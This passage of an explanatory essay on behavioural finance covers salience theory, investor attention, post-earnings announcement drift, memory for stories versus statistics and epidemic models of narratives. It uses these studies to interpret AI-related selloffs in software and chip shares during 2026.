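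In a month with 20 trading days, each day should count for 5%. With δ at 0.7, the most salient day counts for 30%, and the five most salient days together count for 83%. A share that fell 16% on one day and gained about 0.5% on each of the other 19 has an ordinary average return of about −0.3% a day, but a salience-weighted average of about −4.5%. The share's salience value is the salience-weighted average minus the ordinary one. A strongly negative value means that a striking fall dominates investors' impression of the share, and the theory predicts that the share is too cheap and will do better than others over the next month.

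The weights depend only on rank, so the top-ranked day in a dull month gets the same 30% weight as a crash would.

Using data from 1926 to 2015, Cosemans and Frehen sorted American shares into ten groups by salience value each month and recorded the next month's returns. Swedroe (2021) reports the published figures in *What does salience theory tell us about stock returns?*. Shares with the most striking gains earned 1.28% a month less than those with the most striking falls when every company counted equally, and 0.60% less when companies were weighted by market value. Those figures exclude shares priced below $5. In the 2017 draft, which included them, the gaps were 1.91% and 0.80%.

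Some of the other findings are hard to explain as a reward for risk. The gap was wider after months of high investor sentiment and among shares that were small, hard to trade or mostly owned by individuals. Cosemans and Frehen also rebuilt the measure using returns from one morning's opening price to the next, which small investors rarely see. This version predicted nothing, although the businesses and their news were the same. When they compared each share's return with zero instead of the market's return in the draft, the measure lost almost half its predictive power, so the contrast with other shares seems to matter as well as the size of the move.

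But the effect is small compared with the AI selloffs. The value-weighted gap of 0.60% a month between the two most extreme tenths of the market is the better guide for companies as large as Salesforce or Micron. Mispricing of this kind could explain only a small part of the software index's 26% fall, unless salience affects investors much more when they judge a story about the next decade than when they look at a month of daily returns.

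The effect may partly reflect short-term reversal, a known pattern in which one month's worst-performing shares tend to beat its best performers the next month. The two patterns overlap because a share with a striking fall has often had a bad month. In the draft's regressions, a typical increase in the salience value went with a return 0.64% lower the next month. Controlling for last month's return and 13 other characteristics reduced that difference by nearly two thirds, to 0.23%, which is still well above what chance would produce.

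Cakici and Zaremba (2022), in *Salience theory and the cross-section of stock returns*, studied 49 countries over three decades and found that short-term reversal explained a substantial part of the salience effect. The rest came mainly from microcaps, the smallest listed companies, and appeared mostly after severe market falls and jumps in volatility. They found no salience effect outside microcaps and extreme conditions.

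This is a serious problem for explaining the software selloff with salience theory, because the companies in the S&P 500 software index are among the largest in the world. The theory could still apply under the exception for extreme conditions, particularly to chips in November 2026.

### Standing out from the market or from peers

Chen, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Salience and Short-term Momentum and Reversals*, did find an effect among large companies in a study of American shares from December 1983 to December 2021. They instead compared each share's monthly return with that of its peers, which they defined as companies that the same analysts cover. Their score is close to the formula above but leaves out θ and measures returns in excess of the risk-free rate. If a share loses 20% in a month while its peers lose 1%, it scores about 0.90. If its peers lose 18%, it scores about 0.05.

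Among shares that stood out, the past month's winners earned 1.30% less than the losers in the next month, while among shares that moved with their peers, the winners earned 1.41% more. Investors seem to have overreacted to returns that stood out and underreacted to those that did not. For the 500 largest companies, the gaps were 0.90% and 0.98%, in the same directions. The reversals faded within about two months, whereas the underreaction lasted up to a year. After a good month, analysts' forecasts were also too optimistic about companies that had stood out, compared with those that had not.

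The pattern disappeared when Chen and colleagues compared returns with the whole market instead of with peers, but Cosemans and Frehen found their effect with either comparison. The choice matters a great deal when a whole industry sells off. Salesforce, ServiceNow and Intuit fell by similar amounts in January 2026. All three losses would have stood out in most markets, but none stood out much from the other two. Losses like these count as unremarkable when compared with peers, and prices tend to keep moving in the same direction after unremarkable returns.

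That is what happened in February. It fits the view that investors were slow to take in bad news about software at least as well as it fits the view that they panicked. But one episode is weak evidence, and the study ranks companies against one another, so its results may not apply when a whole industry falls together.

### Getting noticed in the first place

Investors can choose among thousands of companies, and where a piece of news appears helps determine whether they see it. Anastassia Fedyk's *Front-Page News* compared articles of similar importance on Bloomberg terminals, the screens that many professional investors use for news and prices. Articles placed on the front page were followed by more trading and much faster price moves than the others. Prices eventually responded to the less prominent articles too, so placement mainly affected how quickly these professionals reacted.

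A label can also attract attention. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that adopted internet-style names, such as those ending in ".com", during the boom of the late 1990s. The companies' shares jumped around the announcement, even when they did little business online. The new names gave investors almost no information about future cash, but linked the companies to a story that everyone was following. Investors who sold everything labelled "software" in 2026 may have made a similar mistake in the other direction, though software companies at least shared a way of charging customers that AI could plausibly undermine.

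Those are studies of prices. To find out who trades when a share attracts attention, researchers need investors' own records. Barber and Odean (2008), in *All That Glitters*, had records from three American brokers, including 78,000 households at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996, and from 43 professional money managers. They could not observe attention directly, so they looked for its traces: unusually heavy trading, an extreme return the day before, or a mention in the Dow Jones news feed. For each group of shares they calculated

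**imbalance = (purchases − sales) / (purchases + sales)**

At the large discount broker, the imbalance was −18.15% for the tenth of shares with the quietest trading compared with their own past, and +29.5% for the busiest twentieth. This means that households' purchases made up about 41 of every 100 trades in the quiet shares and 65 in the busy ones. The direction of the news hardly mattered, since these households made nearly twice as many purchases as sales in shares whose returns had been among the worst 5% the day before.

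Barber and Odean attribute this to a difference between buying and selling. Buyers have thousands of shares to search through and tend to consider those they have noticed. Sellers usually choose among shares they already own, and the median household owned only two or three. Almost none of these households sold short, which means selling borrowed shares. Bad news about a company therefore reaches many people who could buy its shares but only a few who could sell them.

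Professional managers showed the opposite tendency. Those who looked for cheap shares had an imbalance of about +35% in the quietest shares and +5% in the busiest. They were still net buyers of the busy shares, so other investors must have sold households those shares. The sample included only 43 managers, too few to represent professionals in general.

Heavy trading is an imperfect sign of attention, because a few large funds can produce it among themselves. *In Search of Attention* (Da, Engelberg and Gao, 2010) instead uses Google searches, which show that somebody looked for information. The paper covers companies in the Russell 3000, an index of most of the American market by value, from 2004 to 2008. When searches for a share rose, its price tended to rise over the next two weeks and fall back within the year. The searches probably came mostly from small investors, because professionals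 have better tools.

Buying shares that attract attention has been costly. In *Resolving a Paradox*, Barber, Lin and Odean tested a strategy that bought the shares small investors were buying most heavily and bet against those they were selling most heavily. The strategy lost 14.8% a year among shares in which small investors did a lot of the trading, but gained 6.6% among other shares. Small investors had concentrated their purchases in the attention-grabbing shares that later did badly.

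### Why attention alone does not explain a selloff

These findings count against the idea that a vivid story about AI drives prices down by attracting attention. Small investors respond to attention by buying, which should support a falling price. If Thomson Reuters' 16% fall drew the attention of a million people who had never thought about its shares, the research suggests that more of them would have bought than sold.

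Salience theory predicts the reverse. A striking fall leads investors to give too much weight to the downside, so they undervalue the share and it later recovers. Cosemans and Frehen tested the two predictions by separating shares with striking falls from those with striking gains. The more a fall stood out, the higher the share's return in the next month. These shares had therefore been too cheap, as salience theory predicts. Attention-driven buying would have made them too expensive. Most of the salience effect remained when they compared only shares that had attracted similar attention, by measures such as trading volume and extreme returns.

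Attention and salience may act at different stages. Attention determines which shares an investor considers, and salience then affects what the investor thinks each one is worth. In a selloff, a headline about AI would draw many investors' attention to a software company. The contrast between its fall and the rest of the market would then make some of them unwilling to pay the old price, while others would see a bargain.

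If so, salience should matter less when investors pay less attention. In *Investor attention and the salience effect in the Chinese stock market*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a distraction and compared it with other years between 2011 and 2023. During the pandemic, small investors read and posted less about individual shares on Guba, a popular Chinese stock forum, while professional investors took part in more meetings and other exchanges with companies. The salience effect weakened, especially for shares with striking falls, and Lu and colleagues conclude that attention causes the effect.

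The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The argument holds only if the pandemic changed how much attention people paid but not how much a given return stood out. Yet the paper also suggests that falls became less distinctive because there was so much other bad news. If so, both changed, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. The pandemic also brought lockdowns and unusual volatility, either of which could have altered returns.

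The salience effect is strongest among shares that small investors own, yet brokerage records show small investors buying after steep falls. Both findings can be true if many households buy, but only at a price well below what they would have paid before the fall. The brokerage study counts trades and the salience studies infer beliefs from later returns, so neither shows both what an investor believed and what that same investor did.

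The brokerage records are also about 30 years old. Today someone worried about AI can sell an entire industry with one order by selling a fund such as IGV, without searching for anything. The one-day withdrawal of $700 million from that fund shows that money can leave this way, but it doesn't show who withdrew it.

Attention-driven selling is more likely to come from professionals than from small investors. Barber and Odean point out that their argument about small investors applies less to institutions, which own many more stocks and often sell short. Institutions therefore have a long list to search when they sell as well as when they buy. A fund manager with 300 holdings cannot review them all in a morning. When a front-page article on the terminal connects AI with legal research, Thomson Reuters may be the first holding the manager reconsiders and sells.

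## What investors overlook: routine company data

A fund manager who spends the morning reconsidering Thomson Reuters has less time for the other 299 holdings. If investors cannot take in all public information on the day it appears, prices will reflect some of it late. Researchers have looked for such delays in the news that is easiest to miss, which comes on a regular schedule, in small amounts, or where few people look. Many of a software company's operating figures fit that description.

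DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, model a market in which some investors notice news immediately and the rest notice it later. Suppose the news justifies a 10% rise. The attentive investors buy, but each extra share adds to their risk, so they stop before the price has risen the full 10%. If it rises 6% at first, the other 4% follows once everybody has caught up. Distraction therefore delays part of the price move without changing its final size. In the model, the share of investors who were distracted is at least as large as the delayed share of the move, here 40%.

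### Earnings reports and the days they appear

The best-known delay in investors' reactions to company data follows quarterly earnings. Researchers rank companies by *earnings surprise*, the gap between reported and expected earnings, and then track the shares. Shares tended to keep rising for at least 60 days after good surprises and to keep falling after bad ones, although the price should adjust fully on the day of the announcement. This pattern is called post-earnings announcement drift.

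Bernard and Thomas (1989), in *Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift*, found no evidence that the extra return was a reward for risk. According to Wikipedia's *Post–earnings-announcement drift*, companies with the best surprises beat those with the worst in 41 of 48 quarters between 1974 and 1985. A risky bet should lose more often than that. The article also cites their 1990 paper, in which 25 to 30% of the drift came in the few days around the next earnings announcements, about 5% of trading days. Investors had apparently not worked out what one quarter's results implied for the next, so the next results surprised them again.

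If inattention causes the drift, the drift should be larger when investors are busy. Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2007), in *Driven to Distraction*, tested this by counting how many other companies reported on the same day. On the quietest days, stocks with the best tenth of earnings surprises beat those with the worst tenth by 7.07% around the announcement and by another 2.81% over the next 60 trading days. On the most crowded days, the gap was 5.67% around the announcement and another 7.41% afterward. The pattern held after they controlled for company size, analyst coverage and the calendar.

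The two gaps add up to about 10% on quiet days and 13% on crowded ones. Distraction alone should have left the totals equal, so something else probably differs between the two groups. Still, it is hard to see why else a crowded day would weaken the first response and strengthen the later one. Hirshleifer and colleagues also found that distraction affected reactions to good surprises more than bad ones, and that news from other industries distracted investors more than news from the same industry. A software company with a strong quarter would therefore have been wise to avoid reporting on a day full of announcements from banks and retailers.

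The evidence on Fridays has held up less well. DellaVigna and Pollet studied 143,583 announcements from January 1995 to June 2006, including 8,166 made on Fridays, when the approaching weekend might distract investors. The immediate response to Friday announcements was 15% weaker than on other days, and the delayed response was 70% stronger. About 60% of the total response to Friday announcements was delayed, compared with 40% for other days.

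They conceded that they could not fully control for differences between the companies, and those differences turned out to matter. In *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, Vedrashko (2016) describes work with Roni Michaely and Amir Rubin on companies that had announced news on a Friday at least once. These companies got weaker responses on every day of the week. When the three compared announcements only within this group, responses on Fridays were similar to those on other days.

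Time of day seems to matter more. IR Magazine's *Friday* (2014) reports that announcements made after trading hours or on busy days led to fewer news stories and fewer downloads of company filings. *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, 2016) reports that Friday evening announcements contained the worst news and were followed by the largest price drift.

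### Small steps, distant customers and changed wording

Investors can also miss news because no single piece of it is large enough to notice. Da, Gurun and Warachka (2014), in *Frog in the Pan*, named their paper after the tale of the frog that stays in slowly heating water. They studied *momentum*, the tendency of the past year's winning shares to keep beating its losers, and measured whether each share had moved in many small steps or a few large ones:

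**ID = sign of the past return × (% of days with a fall − % of days with a rise)**

A low score means the price moved in small steps. For example, two shares could each lose 20% over 250 trading days. If one fell on 150 days and rose on 100, it scores −1 × (60% − 40%) = −0.20. If the other lost as much through a few steep drops, but fell on only 110 days and rose on 140, it scores −1 × (44% − 56%) = +0.12.

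After small steps, past winners beat past losers by 5.94% over the next six months, but after large steps they trailed the losers by 2.07%. The gains that followed small steps did not reverse later, which suggests that investors had been slow to react rather than too excited. Analysts' forecast errors were also larger after small steps, and press coverage weakened the effect.

The score is flawed because it ignores the size of each day's move. Six daily gains of 2 get the same score as five gains of 1 and one of 7. It also infers the flow of news from prices, although a version based on changes in analysts' forecasts gave similar results. *What Explains Momentum?* (Goyal, Jegadeesh and Subrahmanyam, 2022) tested the score in 49 markets outside the United States, excluding the smallest companies. The score explained momentum better than any rival measure the paper tested, including measures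 of overconfidence and risk.

Sometimes the relevant news is about another company. American companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, and *Economic Links and Predictable Returns* (Cohen and Frazzini, 2008) used these disclosures to match suppliers with customers from 1980 to 2004. In June 2001 the golf company Callaway cut its sales forecast, and its shares fell 30% in two days. Callaway bought half the output of Coastcast, which made golf club heads. Coastcast's share price did not move at first, and analysts did not change their forecasts for the company. The price fell over the following two months.

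Across all such pairs, buying suppliers whose customers had just done well and betting against those whose customers had done badly earned 1.55% a month. Suppliers' share prices reacted sooner when the mutual funds that owned the supplier also owned its customer. By 2026 most chip investors already knew that Nvidia sells to the companies building data centres. These disclosures help less in software, because a large software company typically has thousands of customers, none near the 10% threshold, so an investor cannot look up which employers are cutting the staff who use its product.

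*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared the wording of each American company's annual and quarterly reports with that of its reports a year earlier, using filings from 1995 to 2014. One of its measures, cosine similarity, counts how often each word appears in two texts and calculates how closely the counts match. "We expect demand to increase" scores 0.91 against "We expect worldwide demand to increase" and 0.40 against "We expect weakness in sales".

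Shares of companies that left their reports mostly unchanged later outperformed shares of those that changed them most by 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month. The gap was 1.88 points when comparing only the section on risks. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, but fell months later when the companies' problems became public.

In February 2010, for example, the medical company Baxter filed an annual report that mentioned its Colleague infusion pump nearly three times as often as the previous report had. The shares did not react to the filing, but that spring they fell more than 20% in the two weeks around New York Times articles about tighter regulation and a recall of the pump.

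Few people read these documents closely. The average annual report in the sample had about 44,000 words. Cohen and colleagues cite a finding that investors downloaded a typical report from the regulator's website only 28 times just after its release. When a larger share of readers also downloaded the previous year's report, presumably to compare the two, the later returns were smaller.

### How much of this survives

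Most of these studies use old data, and markets have changed. Martineau's *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift* (2022) repeated the basic test on 312,462 announcements from 1984 to 2019. He sorted surprises into ten ranks and estimated how much each step up the ranks added to the return, first around the announcement and then over the rest of the next 60 trading days. The figures below multiply his estimates by nine, the number of steps from the lowest rank to the highest, and leave out microcaps (companies smaller than four fifths of those on the New York Stock Exchange).

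| Period | Gap around the announcement | Gap over the rest of the 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1990 | about 2% | about 3% |
| 2001–2005 | about 7% | about 2% |
| 2016–2019 | about 11% | about −2% |

In the 1980s, more than half of the price response to earnings news came late, but by the end of the sample prices responded fully at once and then reversed slightly. Martineau finds that this delayed response, known as drift, ended in 2006 for all stocks except microcaps, where it lasted another decade. One reason may be that high-frequency traders, who now post most quotes, adjust them to the news before anyone trades.

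Two papers accepted for publication in 2025 found that the drift still exists, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?*. Both included microcaps, which make up about 3% of the market's value but a large share of its companies. The finance professor Avanidhar Subrahmanyam reran one of the tests on data from February 2001 to December 2024. With every company included, the drift had a t-statistic of 2.18, just above the usual threshold of 2 for statistical significance. Without microcaps, it was 1.43. This gives little reason to expect a drift in a company the size of Salesforce, though it does not prove that the drift is zero.

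The findings on Fridays and crowded days concern the same drift, so they probably no longer apply to large companies either. The customer data end in 2004 and the American momentum data in 2007. *Lazy Prices* describes the delay most likely to still affect large companies. Its sample runs to 2014, its results give large companies more weight, and the companies that changed their reports were larger on average than those that did not.

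Software can compare two annual reports in seconds, so automated reading could also have closed this gap. Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes language processing as an increasingly relevant and valuable tool in investment management, but wide use is not evidence that prices now reflect everything in the reports.

In *FinVision*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model on 87,940 pairs, each matching management's account of a year with the company's share price chart for that year. Given a new account, the model draws the chart that would usually go with it. The further the real chart was from the drawn one, the worse the company's later returns and operating results tended to be. Share prices therefore did not yet reflect some of the information in the text. But the filings date from 1996 to 2020, before language models were in wide use, so it is unclear whether prices still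 miss this information.

ServiceNow's subscription growth was a headline figure in January 2026, so investors who sold the shares afterwards had probably seen it. Investors are more likely to overlook figures further down in a company's reports, and some of those are more relevant to the threat from AI than revenue is.

### The quiet figures in software

Four measures would show customers leaving, shrinking their contracts or refusing to commit.

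| Measure | Definition | Where and how often |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal rate | The share of expiring contracts, by value, that customers renew | Voluntary. ServiceNow gives it every quarter; Salesforce instead gives attrition, the share of business lost |
| Contracted future revenue | Revenue that customers have signed for but the company has not yet booked. Filings call it remaining performance obligations (RPO), and *current* RPO is the part due within 12 months | Accounting rules require the total in the notes to quarterly and annual reports, though companies may leave out contracts of a year or less |
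| Seat count | The number of users that customers pay for | Rarely published. Microsoft has given quarterly growth in business seats for its Office products |
| Net revenue retention | This year's revenue from customers who were already there a year ago, divided by their revenue then | Voluntary, usually quarterly, in earnings releases or on calls with analysts. Snowflake is one example |

These measures can give different results for the same customer. Suppose a customer with 1,000 seats renews its contract but keeps only 800 of them, at a 5% higher price per seat. The renewal rate is 100% because the customer stayed, and ServiceNow's definition excludes changes in price or number of users. But the seat count is down 20%, and net revenue retention is 0.80 × 1.05, or 84%. Someone worried that AI agents will replace office workers would learn a great deal more from the seat count, which companies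 publish least, than from the renewal rate, which is almost useless for this purpose.

Net revenue retention is the best substitute, but companies define it differently, and some publish an average over the past year, so changes show up late. It also combines the effects of seats and prices, so a company that loses 10% of its seats and raises prices by 10% would report 99%.

Contract length is another clue. A customer unsure what AI will be able to do in 2029 might renew for one year instead of three, at the same yearly price. Just after signing, current RPO would be the same either way, but total RPO from that customer would be two thirds lower with the one-year contract. Analysts tend to focus on the current figure, as they did with Salesforce's forecast in December 2026. The total better shows how far ahead customers are willing to commit, although a few large contracts signed early or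 late can distort it.

None of these figures could have settled the argument during the software selloff. If customers sign for three years and their renewal dates are spread evenly, about one in twelve comes up for renewal each quarter. Even if every one of them cut its seats by 20%, the company would lose only 1.7% of its seats in a quarter, and a price rise or a few new customers could hide the loss. After a year it would have lost 6.7%. The accounts would show a series of small disappointments. Da and colleagues found that it took up to eight months for prices to reflect this kind of news.

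## What investors remember: stories against statistics

Investors can read a company's renewal rate and later forget it. Share prices depend on what investors believe when they trade, which may be weeks after the results came out, and by then many are relying partly on memory.

*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) measured how quickly stories and statistics lose their influence on people's beliefs. After one day, the average effect of a statistic had faded by 73%, compared with 32% for a story.

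### The experiment

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) describe the task in a working paper with the same title. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and the main experiment had a final sample of 984. Each participant considered three hypothetical products, such as a restaurant or a video game, and guessed how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each product would be positive. Participants knew that every possible share of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible starting guess was 50%.

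For one product, the participant then saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another, the participant saw a story, which gave a single review's rating and six or seven sentences about the reviewer's experience. In one story, a man called Justin waits a long time for stale-looking sushi, puts up with a rude waiter and decides never to return. For the third product, the participant saw no information. Participants guessed straight away and then once more the next day, without seeing the information again. They knew beforehand that they would need to remember it, and a more accurate guess gave them a better chance of a $30 bonus.

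The effect on belief is the number of percentage points by which the guess moved away from 50% in the direction of the information.

| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on belief straight away | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Effect one day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of participants who recalled the type of information and whether it was good or bad | 27% | 61% |

The first guess separates the effect of persuasion from that of memory. Statistics moved it slightly more than stories did, so stories were not more convincing. Nobody learned anything new overnight, so the change by the next day must come from memory.

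Most of the gap came from people who forgot the information altogether. Participants who remembered what kind of information they had seen, and which way it pointed, held almost the same belief as the day before, whether it was a story or a statistic. A remembered statistic therefore keeps its effect on belief about as well as a remembered story, but far fewer people remember statistics. Only 7% could give the exact figures.

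Participants recalled good and bad reviews about equally often, and negative statistics lost their effect faster than positive ones. The same process could therefore have helped an optimistic story about AI push chip shares up in early 2026.

### Cues and interference

Graeber and colleagues explain the gap with a model of how people retrieve memories. A question about a restaurant acts as a cue, which brings back memories that resemble it. Those memories compete, and an irrelevant one can come to mind in place of the one the person needs. Psychologists call this interference. In the model,

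**chance of recall = 1 / (1 + the sum of the similarities between the target memory and every other memory)**

where similarity runs from 0, for two memories with nothing in common, to 1, for two identical ones. Suppose a statistic has a similarity of 0.5 to each of two other memories, and a story has a similarity of only 0.1. The chance of recall is 50% for the statistic and 83% for the story. With five other memories instead of two, it drops to 29% and 67%. One percentage looks much like another, but few memories could pass for Justin's dinner.

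If particulars make a memory distinct, adding some to a statistic should make it easier to remember, even if they are invented. In an experiment with 666 people, Graeber and colleagues asked some participants to imagine a typical review and write it down. This gave them no new information and barely changed their first guesses. A day later, though, they recalled the statistic more often than participants who had not imagined a review (43% against 33%), and it still moved their beliefs more (7.3 points against 5.4).

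With only one product, statistics lasted about as well as stories. The gap grew with three products and again with six, mainly because people forgot more of the statistics. By analogy, an analyst who follows a handful of software companies may well remember their renewal rates, but a manager with 300 holdings probably won't.

Stories can also interfere with one another. In another experiment, participants read stories about a bar, a restaurant and a café. The bar story initially moved beliefs by 18.7 points. A day later, its effect was 4.4 points if the other two stories were about food and service, but only 1.3 points if all three were about interior design. Even in the first case, about three quarters of the effect had disappeared, the same proportion as for a statistic in the main experiment.

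This seems to count against the idea that investors remembered stories about AI in February 2026, because they heard dozens of similar ones. But the bar story was positive and the other two were negative, so participants who mixed them up would have guessed in the wrong direction. When similar stories all point the same way, investors could confuse the details and still remember the conclusion. For example, an investor who confuses a story about LegalZoom with one about Thomson Reuters still remembers that AI threatens legal services.

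The evidence is less settled on whether people recall a story more easily when its content fits the cue. In the working paper, 47% of participants recalled the story given for a bar when it was about the bar, and 40% did when it had nothing to do with bars, a difference that could be due to chance. In the published version, a closer fit does improve recall.

### An illustration: one renewal rate and one lost customer

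Suppose an investor hears on Monday that a software company reported that 95% of its customers renewed their contracts, and also that one firm has replaced its software supplier with an AI agent. The investor had expected the company's cash to grow by 5% a year in the long run. The renewal rate alone would raise that forecast to 6%, and the story alone would lower it to 4%, so on Monday they cancel out.

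The table applies the experiment's average fading rates to these invented numbers. It is an illustration, not a finding about real investors. The prices come from P = D / (r − g), where D is next year's payment and r, the discount rate, is 9%.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the renewal rate on expected growth | +1.00 points | +0.27 points |
| Effect of the story | −1.00 points | −0.68 points |
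| Expected growth | 5.00% | 4.59% |
| Price the investor would pay | 25.0 × D | 22.7 × D |

By Tuesday the investor would pay 9% less for the share, although nothing has happened since Monday. With these fading rates, the story outweighs the renewal rate on Tuesday as long as its initial effect was more than 40% as large as the renewal rate's. If the story had lowered the forecast by only half a point, for example, the investor would have expected growth of 5.5% on Monday and slightly less than 5% on Tuesday.

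Individual beliefs would not fade this smoothly, because people mostly either remember a piece of information or forget it. If investors remembered as often as the participants did, and recalled each item independently, about 45% would recall only the story on Tuesday and about 11% only the renewal rate. The rest would recall both or neither. Far more investors would then expect growth of 4% than 6%.

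Forgetting the renewal rate makes Tuesday's price less accurate than Monday's if the rate deserved the weight investors gave it. But if an investor relied on it too heavily on Monday, forgetting it might improve their estimate, because renewal rates don't reflect seats cut by customers who renew. The story is weak evidence about how many customers will leave, since 5% were leaving anyway, but it does show that an agent can do the job.

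### What changes when professionals have money at stake

Graeber and colleagues excluded participants who admitted to writing the information down. Professional investors write nearly everything down and can find a renewal rate in seconds. They rely on memory less to recall the figure than to think of looking it up. They also have more at stake than the participants, who were offered a chance at $30.

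Experience could also help investors remember statistics. The participants saw each statistic once, about a product they had never heard of. An analyst who has followed a company for ten years will know its usual renewal rate and why it dipped in a bad year, and that sort of context made statistics easier to remember in the experiment. But investors have to remember company results for much longer than a day, and during a selloff they hear the story again every morning. The rates of 73% and 32% are therefore poor estimates for investors. It is more plausible that investors, like the participants, forget bare figures faster than stories, at least among those who follow many companies and do not check the figures.

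In a policy brief, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) conclude that statistics persuade best just before people act, and stories persuade best when there is a delay. Companies report four times a year, so their figures are fresh for only a few days each quarter, but investors trade throughout the quarter.

### From memories to probabilities

*Memory and Probability* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that connects remembering a story about a lost customer with expecting more customers to leave. In the model, people estimate how likely an event is by retrieving experiences from memory. The question cues experiences that resemble the event, while other experiences interfere with recall. The more easily people can recall cases that fit, the more likely the event seems.

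The wording of a question can therefore change the answer. An investor asked whether customers will leave a software company "because they built their own tools with AI" might think of Cursor, which dropped Sanity's product in December 2025. The same investor may not think of Cursor if asked only whether customers will leave. Customers can't be more likely to leave for that reason than to leave at all, but it may well seem that way.

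In the model, people overestimate unlikely events when something brings them to mind and neglect them otherwise. This is consistent with both explanations of the software selloff. Before January 2026, few investors had much reason to think about customers replacing their software with AI, so they may have underestimated the odds and paid too much for the shares. The stories that followed could have corrected that mistake or led investors to overestimate the odds.

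People can also imagine a future with no close precedent by combining things they remember. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) studied this with 1,500 participants and a task closer to investing. Participants judged hypothetical companies after seeing one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a short story about, for instance, an exceptional management team. They then learned for certain that some of the recommendations were worthless because they concerned a different company.

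After the correction, bare recommendations still moved participants' beliefs by 1.3 points and recommendations with stories moved them by 4.2, though neither should have had any effect. Memory cannot explain the difference, because participants had just received the correction and answered within minutes. When participants knew from the start that the information was irrelevant, the story still moved their beliefs by 3.5 points. Neutral descriptions of a company had no detectable extra effect, so the stories' influence came from their praise or criticism.

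Musolff and colleagues explain this as follows. A glowing story first brings good companies to mind, which raises participants' starting estimate. They then adjust that estimate for the analyst's recommendation. After the correction, they can undo the adjustment, but they no longer know what their estimate was before the story shifted it. In a related experiment, participants said they could picture a company more vividly after a false story than after a false recommendation alone. Their answers were also further from the truth, but they were slightly more confident in them.

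Conlon and Kwon (2026) found a similar effect for cues that participants knew were uninformative. The cues shifted beliefs by bringing similar possibilities to mind, and separate similarity ratings predicted the size of the shift.

These results help explain how Citrini Research's scenario could have moved investors who knew it was fictional in February 2026. The comparison is loose because the false stories contained no information about the company, whereas a fictional scenario can contain a sound argument about the future. An effect of three or four points on a hypothetical company is also small next to a 26% fall in the software index.

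### Memory among real investors

Trading records show that chance associations affect what investors buy and sell. In *Memory and Trading*, the economist Constantin Charles used the alphabetical order of shares on investors' portfolio statements to identify such associations. Two shares listed next to each other become linked in the investor's memory, even if the businesses have nothing in common. Trading one then makes the investor more likely to trade the other. An increase of one standard deviation in the strength of the link raised that probability by about 5 percentage points.

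These links can affect share prices. Charles, in *Memory moves markets*, studied companies that happened to announce earnings on the same dates. Months later, when only one of them reported, investors remembered the other and bought it. Software companies often report within days of one another, so news about one could easily remind investors of the rest. But the reminder led investors to buy, much as Barber and Odean found for attention, so it doesn't explain by itself why they sell. Selling depends on what else they remember about the company. In *Marketwide Memory*, Charles and Sui (2024) report that investors were less likely to buy back a share when they were more likely to recall a bad experience of trading it.

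For *Investor Memory and Biased Beliefs*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed small investors in China and matched their answers to trading records. The survey covered more than 17,000 investors, according to VoxChina's article of the same title. Investors described the first market episode that came to mind and estimated its return. They also recalled their own returns over periods from one day to five years.

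When the market was rising, investors remembered their past results more favourably and forecast higher returns. Their memories explained their forecasts better than their actual results did, and also affected their trades. If the same process works in reverse, a falling market reminds investors of past losses and makes them more pessimistic, even without a story about AI. Falling prices may therefore have caused some of the pessimism in February and November 2026, which makes the separate effect of the AI story harder to measure.

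Investors also remember events from newspapers, including some they never lived through. Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2016), in *Crash Beliefs From Investor Surveys*, examined 26 years of American surveys and found that both individual and institutional investors thought a severe one-day crash was far more likely than it has been historically. They gave higher odds when the financial press had drawn attention to bad market events.

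*Crash Narratives* (Kim, Goetzmann and Shiller, 2023) examines articles that recall famous crashes. Investors thought a crash was more likely the day after such articles appeared, and the articles coincided with more internet searches about crashes. In a revised version, Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller report that these narratives also predicted market volatility.

Journalists tend to bring up old crashes when markets are already unstable, so a real rise in risk could produce both the articles and the fear. The one-day lag makes it less likely that investors' fear prompted the articles, but risk that builds over several days would produce the same pattern. Even an accurate comparison can remind investors of past crashes. Reports comparing the chip index's losses in November 2026 with those of March 2020 and 2008 may have led investors to think of a pandemic and a banking crisis when they judged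 the demand for chips.

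## How stories spread, and how old news moves prices again

A story about AI can move a share price only once it has reached people who trade the share. *Narrative Economics* (Shiller, 2017) proposed modeling the spread of stories with the equations epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. In those equations, a story spreads because people repeat it, whether or not it is true or new.

### Stories as epidemics

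The basic model dates from 1927. Applied to a story, it divides people into three groups: S is the share who have not heard it, I is the share who are currently telling it, and R is the share who have heard it and lost interest. The share of tellers changes at the rate

**dI/dt = βSI − γI**

The first term is the number of new tellers each day. The contagion rate, β, is how many people a teller would win over in a day if nobody had heard the story yet. Multiplying by S accounts for the many listeners who already know it. The second term is the number of tellers who stop each day, and γ is the fraction of tellers who stop.

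Suppose β is 0.5 a day and γ is 0.25 a day. A teller then stays active for four days on average and, early on, wins over two people in that time, so the story has a *reproduction number* of β/γ = 2. The number of tellers at first doubles about every 2.8 days. If one person in 10,000 is telling the story on the first day, it peaks after about five weeks, when 15% of people are telling it. By then half the population has heard it, and each teller wins over only one more person before stopping. More people hear the story as it declines, and about 80% eventually hear it.

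| β (with γ at 0.25) | Reproduction number | Time for tellers to double at first | Share who eventually hear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | They never do | Almost nobody |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 14 days | 31% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.8 days | 80% |
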